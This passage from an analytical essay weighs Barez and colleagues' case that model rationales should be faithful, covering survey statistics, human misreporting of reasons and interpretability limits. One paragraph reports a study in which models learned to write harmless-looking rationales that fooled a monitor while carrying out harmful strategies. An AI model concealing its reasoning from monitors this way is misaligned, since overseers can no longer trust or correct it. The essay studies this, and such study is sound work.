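| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous vehicles (2025) or robots (2026) | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (2025) or law and finance (2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The overall figure changed little, but the vehicles and robots figure fell from 63% to 38%, so the results for individual fields depend heavily on the method. The medical figure was more stable, but 35 papers are too few for a precise estimate. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 56%.

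A bigger problem is that GPT-4o may have put too many papers in the top two levels. One of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level on 80 of them. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the researcher placed lower. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 there, as in the full survey, the researcher disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Most of the disagreements involved papers that used rationales in their method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the rationales explained the model. The true share of papers in the top two levels could therefore be closer to 12%, plus any that GPT-4o missed, a number the researchers don't report.

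Even 12% would be a substantial minority. The survey also can't show whether the rationales in these papers were unfaithful, and training on rationales may improve a model's accuracy equally whether or not they are faithful. In medicine, the risk depends on how doctors use the explanation. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation may help a doctor check the diagnosis, and a plausible argument is enough for that purpose. It would be dangerous to use the same explanation to judge whether the model will diagnose the next patient correctly.

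### People also misreport their reasons

Some people think faithfulness is too strict a standard, since we rely on other people's explanations even though they are often wrong. Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their decisions. For example, a shopper might list a product's merits when something in the surroundings had actually influenced the choice.

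Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields, we can check people's accounts against other evidence, such as official documents, whereas researchers often use a model's rationale without such a check. This is a good reason to verify rationales, but it doesn't show that they have to be faithful. A doctor can compare a model's diagnosis with a scan as easily as a colleague's. In both cases the scan shows whether the diagnosis is right, but it may not show how the model or the colleague reached it.

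Barez and colleagues also argue that people aren't normally trained to separate what they say from what they think, while developers can train a model to hide its reasoning, even by accident. The contrast with people is overstated, since job interviews and office politics also reward presentable reasons, but the risk for models is real. They cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues based part of the reward on the verdict of a monitor that read the models' rationales. The models learned to write harmless-looking rationales while carrying out harmful strategies. This reply justifies a strict standard for causes that a model might have learned to conceal, but it gives less reason to object when a rationale leaves out a remembered perimeter that agrees with the calculation.

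Their remaining reply is that we may not inspect people's thoughts at will, for legal and moral reasons, but we may inspect a model's activations. That makes it fair to ask more of a model's explanation than of a person's, but it doesn't make the standard achievable. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed methods require substantial resources and scale poorly. Outsiders can't use these methods on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. They can show that the rationale left out a hint, and they can sometimes edit the rationale if the developer allows it. But without access to the activations, they can't show directly that the model used the 13 internally.
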